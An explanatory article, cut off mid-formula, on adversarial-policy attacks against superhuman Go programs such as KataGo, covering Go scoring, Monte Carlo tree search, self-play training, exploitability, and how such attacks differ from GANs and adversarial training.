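# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs, and how they differ from generative adversarial training and self-play

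## How AlphaGo Zero and its successors learn and play Go

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Since the late 2010s, computer programs have played Go better than the best professionals. The strongest programs follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy.

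An adversarial attack on a superhuman Go program tries to beat it by steering the game into positions that the program misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings well above human level. The attacker need not play Go well, and amateurs beat this one. The attacks exploit misjudgements that the program's neural network learned in training and that its search failed to correct, so how they work depends on the rules of Go, the network, the search and the training.

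### Rules and scoring

Stones stay where the players put them unless the opponent captures them. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the open and two in a corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which resembles check in chess except that the owner does not have to respond.

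A group becomes safe by enclosing empty points, called eyes. If it has only one eye and no other liberties, the opponent can capture it by filling that eye. If it has two separate eyes, a stone placed in either one captures nothing because the other is still a liberty, so the group is alive. A group that cannot make two eyes or avoid capture in another way is dead, even while its stones remain on the board. An enclosed point is a false eye if the opponent can put part of the surrounding wall in atari, forcing the owner to fill the point to save those stones. Two opposing groups without two eyes may also surround each other. Usually this leads to a capturing race, in which the group with fewer liberties is usually captured first. Sometimes moving first would let the opponent capture the mover's group, so neither player moves and both groups live in a standoff called seki.

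Without a further rule, a player who loses a single stone could immediately capture the stone that took it, restoring the earlier position, and the captures could repeat forever. The ko rule forbids that immediate recapture, so the player must first move elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Superko extends this rule by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

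A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row normally end the game. White receives a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. In DeepMind's matches it was 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones.

People and computers score Go games differently. Under area scoring, a player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points those stones surround. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. According to SmartGo's beginner introduction, *What is Go?*, players often leave hopeless stones on the board until the end and count them for the opponent.

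Programs mostly use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are written so that a computer can score any final position without judgement. A player gets a point for each of their stones on the board, and for each empty point from which every path of empty points ends at their stones. John Tromp's page *The game of Go* includes agreement on dead stones only as an optional shortcut, and otherwise the board is scored as it stands. Suppose White has walled off a corner of 20 points and Black has left one hopeless stone inside it. Two people would agree that the stone is dead and give White all 20 points. Without that agreement, if the 19 empty points are all connected, Black gets one point for the stone and nobody gets the rest, since they touch both colours. To get the 20 points, White has to capture the stone before the game ends.

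KataGo's training relaxes this slightly. Its rules remove enemy stones inside territory that is "pass-alive", meaning that the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. According to KataGo's rules page, self-play games also stop once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory. Wang and colleagues played their matches under these modified rules, with a komi of 6.5.

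### One network, two outputs

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which is built around a single neural network. The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each the size of the board. Eight mark the current player's stones in the eight most recent positions, eight mark the opponent's, and one records whose turn it is. The history lets the network account for forbidden repetitions, which can't be identified from the current stones alone.

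The data then pass through a long series of convolutional layers. A convolution computes each point's new values from a small patch around it, here three points by three, so information about a distant part of the board needs many layers to arrive. At the end the network splits into two "heads":

- The policy head gives a probability for each of 362 moves, one for every point on the board and one for passing.
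- The value head gives one number between −1 and +1, an estimate of whether the player to move will lose or win.

A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to moves in a position. The policy head is a policy on its own, since a program can just play the head's most probable move. Combining the head with a search produces a much stronger policy.

### Tree search

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by adding one position in each step, called a simulation. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move. Each branch stores how often the search has gone through it and the average value of the positions found beyond it.

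1. Starting from the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest selection score until it reaches a position not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position once, which yields move probabilities for its branches and a value.
3. The program carries the value back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every move on the way and updating the averages.

The selection score of a move *a* is

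Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*))

Here Q(*a*) is the average value so far, P(*a*) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(*a*) is the number of visits to that move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, sets it to 1.1. The second term is an exploration bonus that is proportional to the policy's probability and shrinks as the move is visited more, so the search begins with moves that have a high policy probability and shifts towards moves that have a high average value.

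A small invented case shows the arithmetic. After 100 visits, with c = 1.1, three candidate moves stand like this:

| Move | Probability P | Visits | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.20 | 19 | 0.07 | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Move A has the better average, but B has the higher total, so the next simulation goes to B. Suppose the new position it reaches is bad, with a value of −0.33. B's average drops to 0.05 and its total to about 0.155, so the following simulation returns to A. If the averages stayed where they are, the search would not try move C, which the network rates as nearly worthless, again for several hundred more visits. A short search would therefore miss C if it were the winning move.

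On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to pick the moves that look best for the opponent. It therefore assumes that the opponent evaluates positions the same way the program does.

When the search ends, the program chooses a root move by visit count. In competitive play it takes the most visited move, but in training it sometimes samples moves in proportion to their counts so that the games vary. The number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches, and a program limited to one visit plays from the policy head alone. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

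### The training loop

The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, so the network can learn from the search's results. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played games against itself, running a search before every move. For each position, it stored each move's share of the search visits and, after the game ended, the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict both. In the example above, the policy head gave move A a probability of 0.50 and the search gave it 80 of 100 visits, so training pushes that probability towards 0.80.

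Silver and colleagues wrote the quantity to minimise as

(z − v)² − Σ π(*a*) log p(*a*) + k‖θ‖²

where z is the game's result (+1 or −1) and v is the value head's forecast. The middle term, summed over all moves, is smallest when the policy head's probabilities p match the search's visit shares π. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ, which discourages the network from memorising its games. The improved network makes the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and the cycle repeats.

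In each round, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move, and the network trained on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. A new version replaced the current best for generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. To vary the games, the program mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the move probabilities at the root of each search, and it sampled its first 30 moves instead of always playing the top-ranked one. It also resigned most clearly lost games early to save computation. Self-play games used Tromp–Taylor scoring because human scoring is ambiguous when play stops before the borders are settled, while test games used Chinese rules. Apart from the noise, all the training positions came from the program's own way of playing, which may or may not prepare it for an opponent that plays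 differently.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved, and who copied it

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days, on 29 million games, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught one but lost to it. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the entire board, only late in training, whereas human beginners learn them almost at once.

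DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero, which also played Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind published the method but never released AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders who wanted to study such a program had to build one.

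Facebook's ELF OpenGo reproduced the method on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in about two weeks, and won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. Leela Zero relied on donated computing time, which was slower. Its code came without trained weights, and a community of volunteers set out to compute them, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. KataGo is the most efficient of the three. Its first main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and overtook ELF OpenGo with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

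### What KataGo adds

KataGo keeps the two heads, the search formula and the self-play loop. Much of its training speed comes from giving the network more to learn from each game. A win or a loss is a single, noisy signal for perhaps two hundred moves, and it does not show where on the board the game was decided. Wu therefore had the network also predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point, so that if it misjudges one corner, the error appears at that corner. Another output predicts the opponent's next reply and is used only to improve training.

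Wu also varied the amount of search from turn to turn. A quarter of turns got a full search, and only those became training examples. The program played the rest quickly, with less search, so it could finish more games on the same hardware and give the value head more results to learn from.

KataGo also uses global pooling to compensate for the short reach of convolutions. At several places in the network, it computes averages and maxima over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives ko as the reason, because the right move in one corner can depend on what threats exist in the opposite one. KataGo also receives some hand-made inputs that AlphaGo Zero lacked, including a marker for stones that a ladder would capture. Most other copies of AlphaGo Zero handle one board size and one rule set, but KataGo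 trains on many and receives the rules in force as part of its input. Wu told Wang and colleagues that the exact modified Tromp–Taylor rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting variants that differ only in details such as self-capture and ko.

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected these strengths to make it unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would be informative about weaker systems too. Its developers had already fixed some known weaknesses of earlier Go networks. KataGo was also practical to attack, because anyone can download it and run its network on any position. The project publishes its past networks, from near-beginners to the current best, so an attacker can start on easy opponents and work upwards. Their main target, the strongest network with a reliable rating in 2022, had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days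 to train, about thirty times as many as Wu's original run.

KataGo's public training run began in November 2020 and was still going in late 2026, when its training site listed 106 million self-play games, 1,520 contributors and 958 networks. Since 2022 the search has used a graph instead of a strict tree, so different move orders that reach the same position can share their results. A larger change came with version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, which was the first to support transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In a transformer, every point on the board can draw on information from every other point within a single layer. The first transformer joined the training run on 25 August. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than the older networks, but reported in September that training problems were probably still holding them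 back. Switching to transformers does not by itself remove the weakness that the attacks exploit. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an earlier transformer-based program, which the researchers trained themselves, was still vulnerable.

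## What counts as an attack on a trained policy

Researchers use a definition of attack from game theory, which starts from a victim that has stopped learning. A Go program can lose to many opponents, including later versions of itself, but most of their wins do not count as attacks.

### A game against a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues treat the contest as a two-player zero-sum Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and the players' actions, and a reward for each player. "Zero-sum" means that one player's gain is the other's loss. In Go, the state is the board plus any history the ko rules require, the actions are the legal moves, and the only reward comes at the end, when the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

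The victim plays a fixed policy v, and the adversary plays a policy a. Let u(a, v) be the adversary's average result over many games. The attacker looks for the policy a that maximizes u(a, v).

Fixing v makes this much easier because the victim becomes part of the environment, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Policies*, the work that introduced this kind of attack. The adversary moves, the victim replies by a rule that never changes, and the adversary faces the resulting position. The two-player game becomes a one-player decision problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) sets out the objectives for attacking a policy and for adversarial training, in which the victim learns to withstand its adversary. They differ only in that the attack keeps the victim fixed. Assuming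 a fixed victim is also realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

A threat model specifies what the attacker can know and do. Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access, which means that the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues assume gray-box access, which means that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but cannot see the weights or compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change would move the output most. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers imposed this limit on themselves. The limit makes their method relevant to any program that an attacker can run but not inspect.

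An attacker with white-box access can also see inside the network. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this helps in a simulated football game. Adversaries that could read the victim's internal activations did as well after 5 million timesteps of training as black-box adversaries did after 50 million.

### Best response and exploitability

The best response to v is the policy that scores highest against it. The exploitability of v is

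max over *a* of u(*a*, v) − u\*

where u\* is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. The same quantity can be stated from the victim's side. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which deals with competing robots, defines exploitability as the gap between the value of the game and the policy's worst-case payoff.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter of them, which earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. A mixture of moves earns a weighted average of these figures, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. The value of the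 game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

Finding an opponent's weakness is a separate skill from playing well. The best response here, always choosing paper, beats the victim but loses every round to a player who always chooses scissors. The victim beats that scissors player on average, so the three form a cycle. Perfect play, which picks each move a third of the time, does not exploit the victim at all. It averages zero against everyone, even an opponent who always plays rock, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*.

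Nobody can compute the best response to a Go program, because Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible states. Any adversary still gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well. If the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero. An adversary that wins 90% of such games averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per game, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

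In games like chess and Go, exploitability can give a strong program and a weak one the same score. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, though the first is obviously the better player. They therefore suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for example by the amount of training it takes.

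### Altering what the agent observes

Research on attacking learned policies began with changes to their input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, worked with networks that play Atari video games from the screen image. They borrowed a technique from image classification that computes, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the network further from its preferred action. The technique then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction:

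change = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image and J measures how far the network's output departs from its original choice. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the altered image looks identical to the original once stored in that format. The attack also worked, though less strongly, when the researchers computed the changes on a different network trained for the same game.

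Every change to a Go position is visible, since a point is either empty or holds a stone, so Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for changes that should not matter. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones, usually inside territory that one side already controlled. They used a second program, KataGo with 800 simulations per position, as an examiner to test whether each stone was "meaningless". A stone qualified if playing it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. Because the examiner might make the same mistakes as the victim, the researchers gave it the best move from the original position as a hint.

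Two kinds of failure counted as successful attacks. In a value attack, the victim's estimate of who is winning is roughly right before the position is changed and wrong by at least 0.5 afterward. In a policy attack, the victim picks a good move in the original position, but in the changed position it picks a move that lowers its winning chances by at least 0.5, even though the original move would still be good.

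Without search, all four programs in the study (KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a program called CGI) were vulnerable. Adding up to two stones led them to choose a losing move somewhere in 92% to 97% of games. The researchers tested search only with KataGo, on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. These are the percentages of games in which the attack succeeded:

| Simulations per move | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two |
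|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 10 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 | 84 | 89 | 79 | 100 |
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 68 |

The paper's abstract gives 58% as the success rate for inducing losing moves, but the detailed results give it as the rate for the value attack. The 68% rate comes from only 19 games, so it represents 13 successes. A game counts as a success if even one altered position fools the program, and an average game has about 600,000 candidate positions. The rates therefore show that such positions exist for most games, not that a random extra stone is likely to fool the program. The search was also limited to 50 simulations, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero used in training.

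Three amateur players looked at 100 examples to check that the mistakes were real. They agreed that the added stones were meaningless in every case, quickly in 90% of them and after longer thought in the rest. They could confirm every losing move that a network made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, which tended to be subtler.

Wang and colleagues object that this setting is unrealistic. The network's input includes the recent moves, so the altered input implies that the program has just chosen a seemingly pointless move. An attacker who could force moves on an opponent could win much more easily in other ways, such as by making it resign.

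Some of Lan and colleagues' own results support the first point. They found that the networks rely heavily on the last move. In their leading example, KataGo found the right reply even without search once the input showed an ordinary move as the latest. When they averaged the network's output with its output for a reordered history, the success rate of the one-stone policy attack fell from 84% to 58%. For the attack with up to two stones, it fell only from 100% to 89%, so move order does not obviously explain everything.

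Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. They did show that a program far stronger than any amateur can misread positions that amateurs read correctly, and that a short search often fails to correct the error. This matters to anyone who uses a program for analysis, since they can set up any position they like. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports a similar result in chess. Leela Chess Zero usually gave equivalent positions similar evaluations, but occasionally the evaluations differed widely. In one such failure, in a position from a master-level game, the program recommended a blunder that gave White a chance to mate.

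A related approach searches for difficult starting positions. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for situations in a simulated football game where a trained team did much worse than a reference policy. This method doesn't alter the team's observations or moves, but an opponent would still have to bring about those situations during a match.

### Reaching bad positions by legal play

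An adversarial policy has to reach a position where the victim fails, using only actions that any opponent could take. Gleave and colleagues first showed that such attacks were possible, using simulated humanoid robots. Each robot senses its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, and the adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

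In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the victim runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It crumpled to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers suspected that the runner was reacting badly to the sight of its opponent. To test this, they "masked" the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, more than it had unmasked, but won 99% against the adversary. Masking would not have helped the runner if the adversary had been winning by physically blocking it.

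Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won this game less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. But the same opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout called *Kick and Defend*, so unfamiliar behaviour alone may explain part of the adversary's success there.

The attack also had less success in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did poorly when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the four-legged body gives an adversary fewer joint positions to manipulate, 15 numbers instead of 24.

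Later work often keeps the same restriction. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, the attacker cannot alter the victim's observations, actions or rewards, and can influence the victim only through its own actions. Go programs were harder to attack than the robots because the robots were not superhuman, and because a small change in movement can topple a robot, whereas a Go program has to choose a distinctly wrong move for the attack to work.

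Lan and colleagues doubted that the first Go adversary qualified as an attack, because it won under scoring rules that counted dead stones human players would have removed. Their doubt does not apply to the later cyclic attack, which wins by capturing stones.

### Telling an attack from a stronger player

Researchers disagree on what should count as "adversarial." Casper and colleagues distinguish three properties: an adversary may be effective at making its target fail, subtle enough to escape notice, or specific to one target. They require only effectiveness, which makes every strong Go program an adversary to every weaker one.

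Wang and colleagues ask for more, and their criteria amount to three tests:

- **Win rate.** The adversary should beat the victim reliably.
- **Compute.** It should need much less training than the victim did, and it should not win just by searching more deeply during the game. Otherwise, training KataGo for longer would count as an attack on KataGo.
- **Non-transitivity.** The adversary beats the victim and the victim beats some third player, yet that third player beats the adversary.

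The compute test has no agreed threshold. The robot adversaries trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as their victims, while the strongest Go adversary of 2023 used about 14% as much computation as its victim.

Non-transitivity is the most direct evidence that an adversary is exploiting a particular weakness. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the strongest adversary. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage against humans because its search predicted their moves as if KataGo were playing. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary did not transfer well even to some other versions of KataGo.

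*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) turns similar ideas into goals for a defender. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary to beat it should take a great deal of compute. The paper more tentatively adds that the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more.

### Some hard cases

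A stronger engine can pass the first two tests without being an attack. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with far less computation, but it did so by playing better Go. The professionals who lost to ELF OpenGo would probably not beat KataGo either, so there is no cycle. Wang and colleagues write that if a more efficient method produced a program stronger than KataGo with a fraction of the computation, they would hesitate to call it an attack.

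Suppose an amateur studies a program and finds an opening after which the program always loses a large group. If the amateur can win from there every time but loses to players whom the program beats, the opening passes all three tests and is an attack, though a narrow one. If the opening would work just as well against a professional, it is not an attack, because the amateur has learned a piece of good Go. Playing it against other strong opponents would settle the question. A memorised sequence may also fail because KataGo evaluates randomly chosen rotations and reflections of the board before it moves, so it may not give the same reply twice. The amateur would need to understand the weakness well enough to adapt.

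An attacker who has only records of the victim's games cannot query its network, but could train a substitute that predicts the victim's moves. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) does something similar, training an imitator alongside the adversary. Wang and colleagues report that the imitation took tens of millions of timesteps in simulated control tasks, and they expect Go to need even more. A collection of published games might be far too small.

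The attacker could instead train against an open program and hope that the victim shares its weakness. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo and then tested it on two programs it had not played in training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The attack was far from reliable on these programs, but a player at the adversary's level, about 17 kyu, would normally have almost no chance against either, so these few wins suggest a shared weakness.

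## How an attack differs from generative adversarial training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to imitate data, such as photographs of faces, whereas an attack aims to make one finished system fail. The two are easy to confuse because both set one learned system against another and their formulas are similar. The terms are also confusing, since "adversarial training" without the word "generative" usually means a defence against attacks.

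### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a game between two neural networks. The generator, G, turns random noise z into an artificial example G(z). The discriminator, D, receives an example x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks play for one quantity:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

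E denotes an average, taken over real examples in the first term and generated examples in the second. V is high when the discriminator, D, assigns real examples a high probability of being real and generated examples a low one. Training adjusts D to raise V and the generator, G, to lower it.

For a fixed generator, a short calculation gives the best discriminator. Suppose an outcome x has probability p in the real data and probability q under the generator. It contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this expression as D varies is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is positive for small D, negative for large D, and zero at the maximum:

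D = p / (p + q)

With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero if they match and positive otherwise. The generator therefore does best when q = p. V is then −log 4, or about −1.386 with natural logarithms, and D is one half everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

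Take data with two possible outcomes, A and B, and a generator that produces them equally often:

| Outcome | Data p | Generator q | Best D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.583 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |

V = 0.7 log 0.583 + 0.3 log 0.375 + 0.5 log 0.417 + 0.5 log 0.625 ≈ −1.344

The generator can bring this down to −1.386 by producing A 70% of the time.

If we freeze the discriminator at 0.583 for A and 0.375 for B, only the generator learns. Each A it produces contributes log 0.417 ≈ −0.875 to the second average, and each B contributes log 0.625 ≈ −0.470, so it lowers V most by producing only A. V falls to −1.547, well below the optimum of the full game, even though the generator now imitates the data worse than before. If the discriminator starts learning again, it moves to 0.412 for A and 1 for B. V then rises to −1.152, which is worse for the generator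 than the value it started from.

Goodfellow and colleagues warn against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator can collapse onto too few outputs. In their experiments, they alternated single updates of the two networks. Their proof that the generator ends up matching the data assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and that the generator can represent any distribution, but neither assumption holds for real networks. The same researchers wrote in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) that even the best learning algorithms often seem to fail to converge. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists cycling and collapse among the limitations of GANs.

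### An opponent that cannot respond

An adversary trained against KataGo is like a GAN's generator trained against a frozen discriminator. It can settle on whatever makes KataGo lose, because KataGo never learns to counter it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a GAN's two networks to counterfeiters and police, who improve together until nobody can tell the fakes from real money. Attacking KataGo is easier, like cheating a single vending machine with a fixed coin test, where any metal disc the machine accepts will do, even if no shopkeeper would take it.

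The attacker and a GAN's generator also learn from different feedback. The generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator and indicate how to change each output. The 2020 article likens this to having a mole among the police who reports how they detect fakes. It adds that GANs struggle to generate discrete data, because the gradient has to pass through the generator's output. Go moves are discrete, and Wang and colleagues also did not let their attacker take gradients through KataGo. It learned from games, using only the turns on which it was to move, because the researchers wanted it "to exploit the victim, not mimic it".

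In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodfellow also called a model that always gives the same answer to the same input "a sitting duck", because attackers can keep trying inputs until they find a useful mistake and then repeat it. He suggested models that change every time they make a prediction. A GAN's discriminator also changes throughout training, but the purpose is to improve the generator rather than to protect the discriminator from attack.

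### Adversarial training as a defence

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a problem in robust optimisation, which means choosing a design that does well in the worst allowed case:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of an image classifier, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.

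The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. Mądry and colleagues call this "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network". The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. In practice, the training program computes a damaging version of each image and trains the classifier on it with the correct label. Mądry and colleagues computed this version by applying, in many small steps, the gradient-sign method that Huang and colleagues used on Atari games. After each step, they moved the image back inside the allowed range.

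*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which appeared six months after the GAN paper and also had Ian Goodfellow as first author, trained a classifier on a mixture of clean images and images altered by a single gradient-sign step. Its error rate on such altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Classifiers trained with Mądry and colleagues' stronger version of this method were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% accurate on small colour photographs.

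If the worst-case loss is small, no allowed change can fool the classifier. This guarantee covers only the changes in S, and it holds only if the inner step finds the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging changes might exist.

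The same formula fits Go if the loss becomes u(*a*, *v*), the adversary's average result against the victim, and the allowed changes become every legal way of playing:

min over *v* of max over *a* of u(*a*, *v*)

An attack holds the victim *v* fixed and searches for a best response to it, which is the inner step. Retraining the victim on the attack is part of the outer step. Nobody can compute that best response in Go, so a victim that withstands one adversary may still lose to the next. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's central weakness remained after KataGo was trained on their attack.

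*A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) compares the GAN formula with the one for adversarial training and finds that the main difference lies in what the maximising side can vary. In a GAN it varies the discriminator's weights, and in adversarial training it varies the images. By that measure an attack on a Go program looks more like a GAN, since the attacker trains the weights of a second network. The formulas alone therefore do not settle which method is which, and the practical differences matter more:

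| | Attack on a policy | GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learns | The adversary; the victim stays frozen | Both the generator and the discriminator | The classifier under defence |
| Purpose of the opponent's signal | Shows the adversary which play makes the victim lose | Shows the generator how its output differs from the data | Gives the classifier hard examples to learn from |
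| What researchers keep | A demonstrated failure, and the adversary that produces it | The generator | The classifier |
| What counts as success | The victim loses reliably to an opponent that is cheap to train and otherwise weak | Generated examples have the same distribution as the data | No allowed change raises the loss much |

### Mixed cases

Some attacks contain a GAN. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built a system called AdvGAN that alters images to fool a classifier. It has three networks. A generator receives an image and outputs a small change to it, a discriminator compares the altered image with real ones, and the target classifier labels it. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on a weighted sum of three terms:

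L = L<sub>adv</sub> + α L<sub>GAN</sub> + β L<sub>hinge</sub>

The first term in AdvGAN's loss rewards the generator for making the target give a chosen wrong label. The second is the GAN loss, which uses a discriminator to keep the altered image realistic, and the third penalises large changes. Training doesn't change the target's weights, so AdvGAN is an attack, even though it contains a GAN.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, the full system fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time. Without the GAN term, it still did so 91.1% of the time, so the discriminator helped but the attack did not depend on it. An attack on a Go program doesn't need such a term, because the rules already determine which moves are allowed and the adversary's play doesn't have to look normal.

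AdvGAN's black-box version is harder to categorize because one of its classifiers does learn. The attacker can see only the target's outputs, so Xiao and colleagues trained a stand-in classifier to copy them. They then alternated between training the generator against the stand-in and updating the stand-in with the target's outputs for the newly altered images. A stand-in trained only once, on ordinary images, poorly predicted how the target would classify altered ones. Updating it raised the attack's success rate from 31–87% to 90–94% on three digit classifiers, and from 10% and 13% to 79% and 82% on two classifiers of small photographs. The alternation resembles GAN training, but the target doesn't change, and the stand-in is used only to help find the target's mistakes.

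If the classifier learns alongside the generator, the method becomes a defence. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses this joint training to produce a classifier that resists attack.

The reverse mixture puts policies inside a GAN. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted to learn a policy from recordings of an expert without being told what the expert was trying to achieve. In their method, GAIL, the policy takes the place of the generator. The discriminator receives pairs of a state *s* and an action *a* and estimates whether each pair came from the learner or the expert. Leaving out an optional term that rewards varied behaviour, the two play for

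E<sub>learner</sub>[log D(*s*, *a*)] + E<sub>expert</sub>[log(1 − D(*s*, *a*))]

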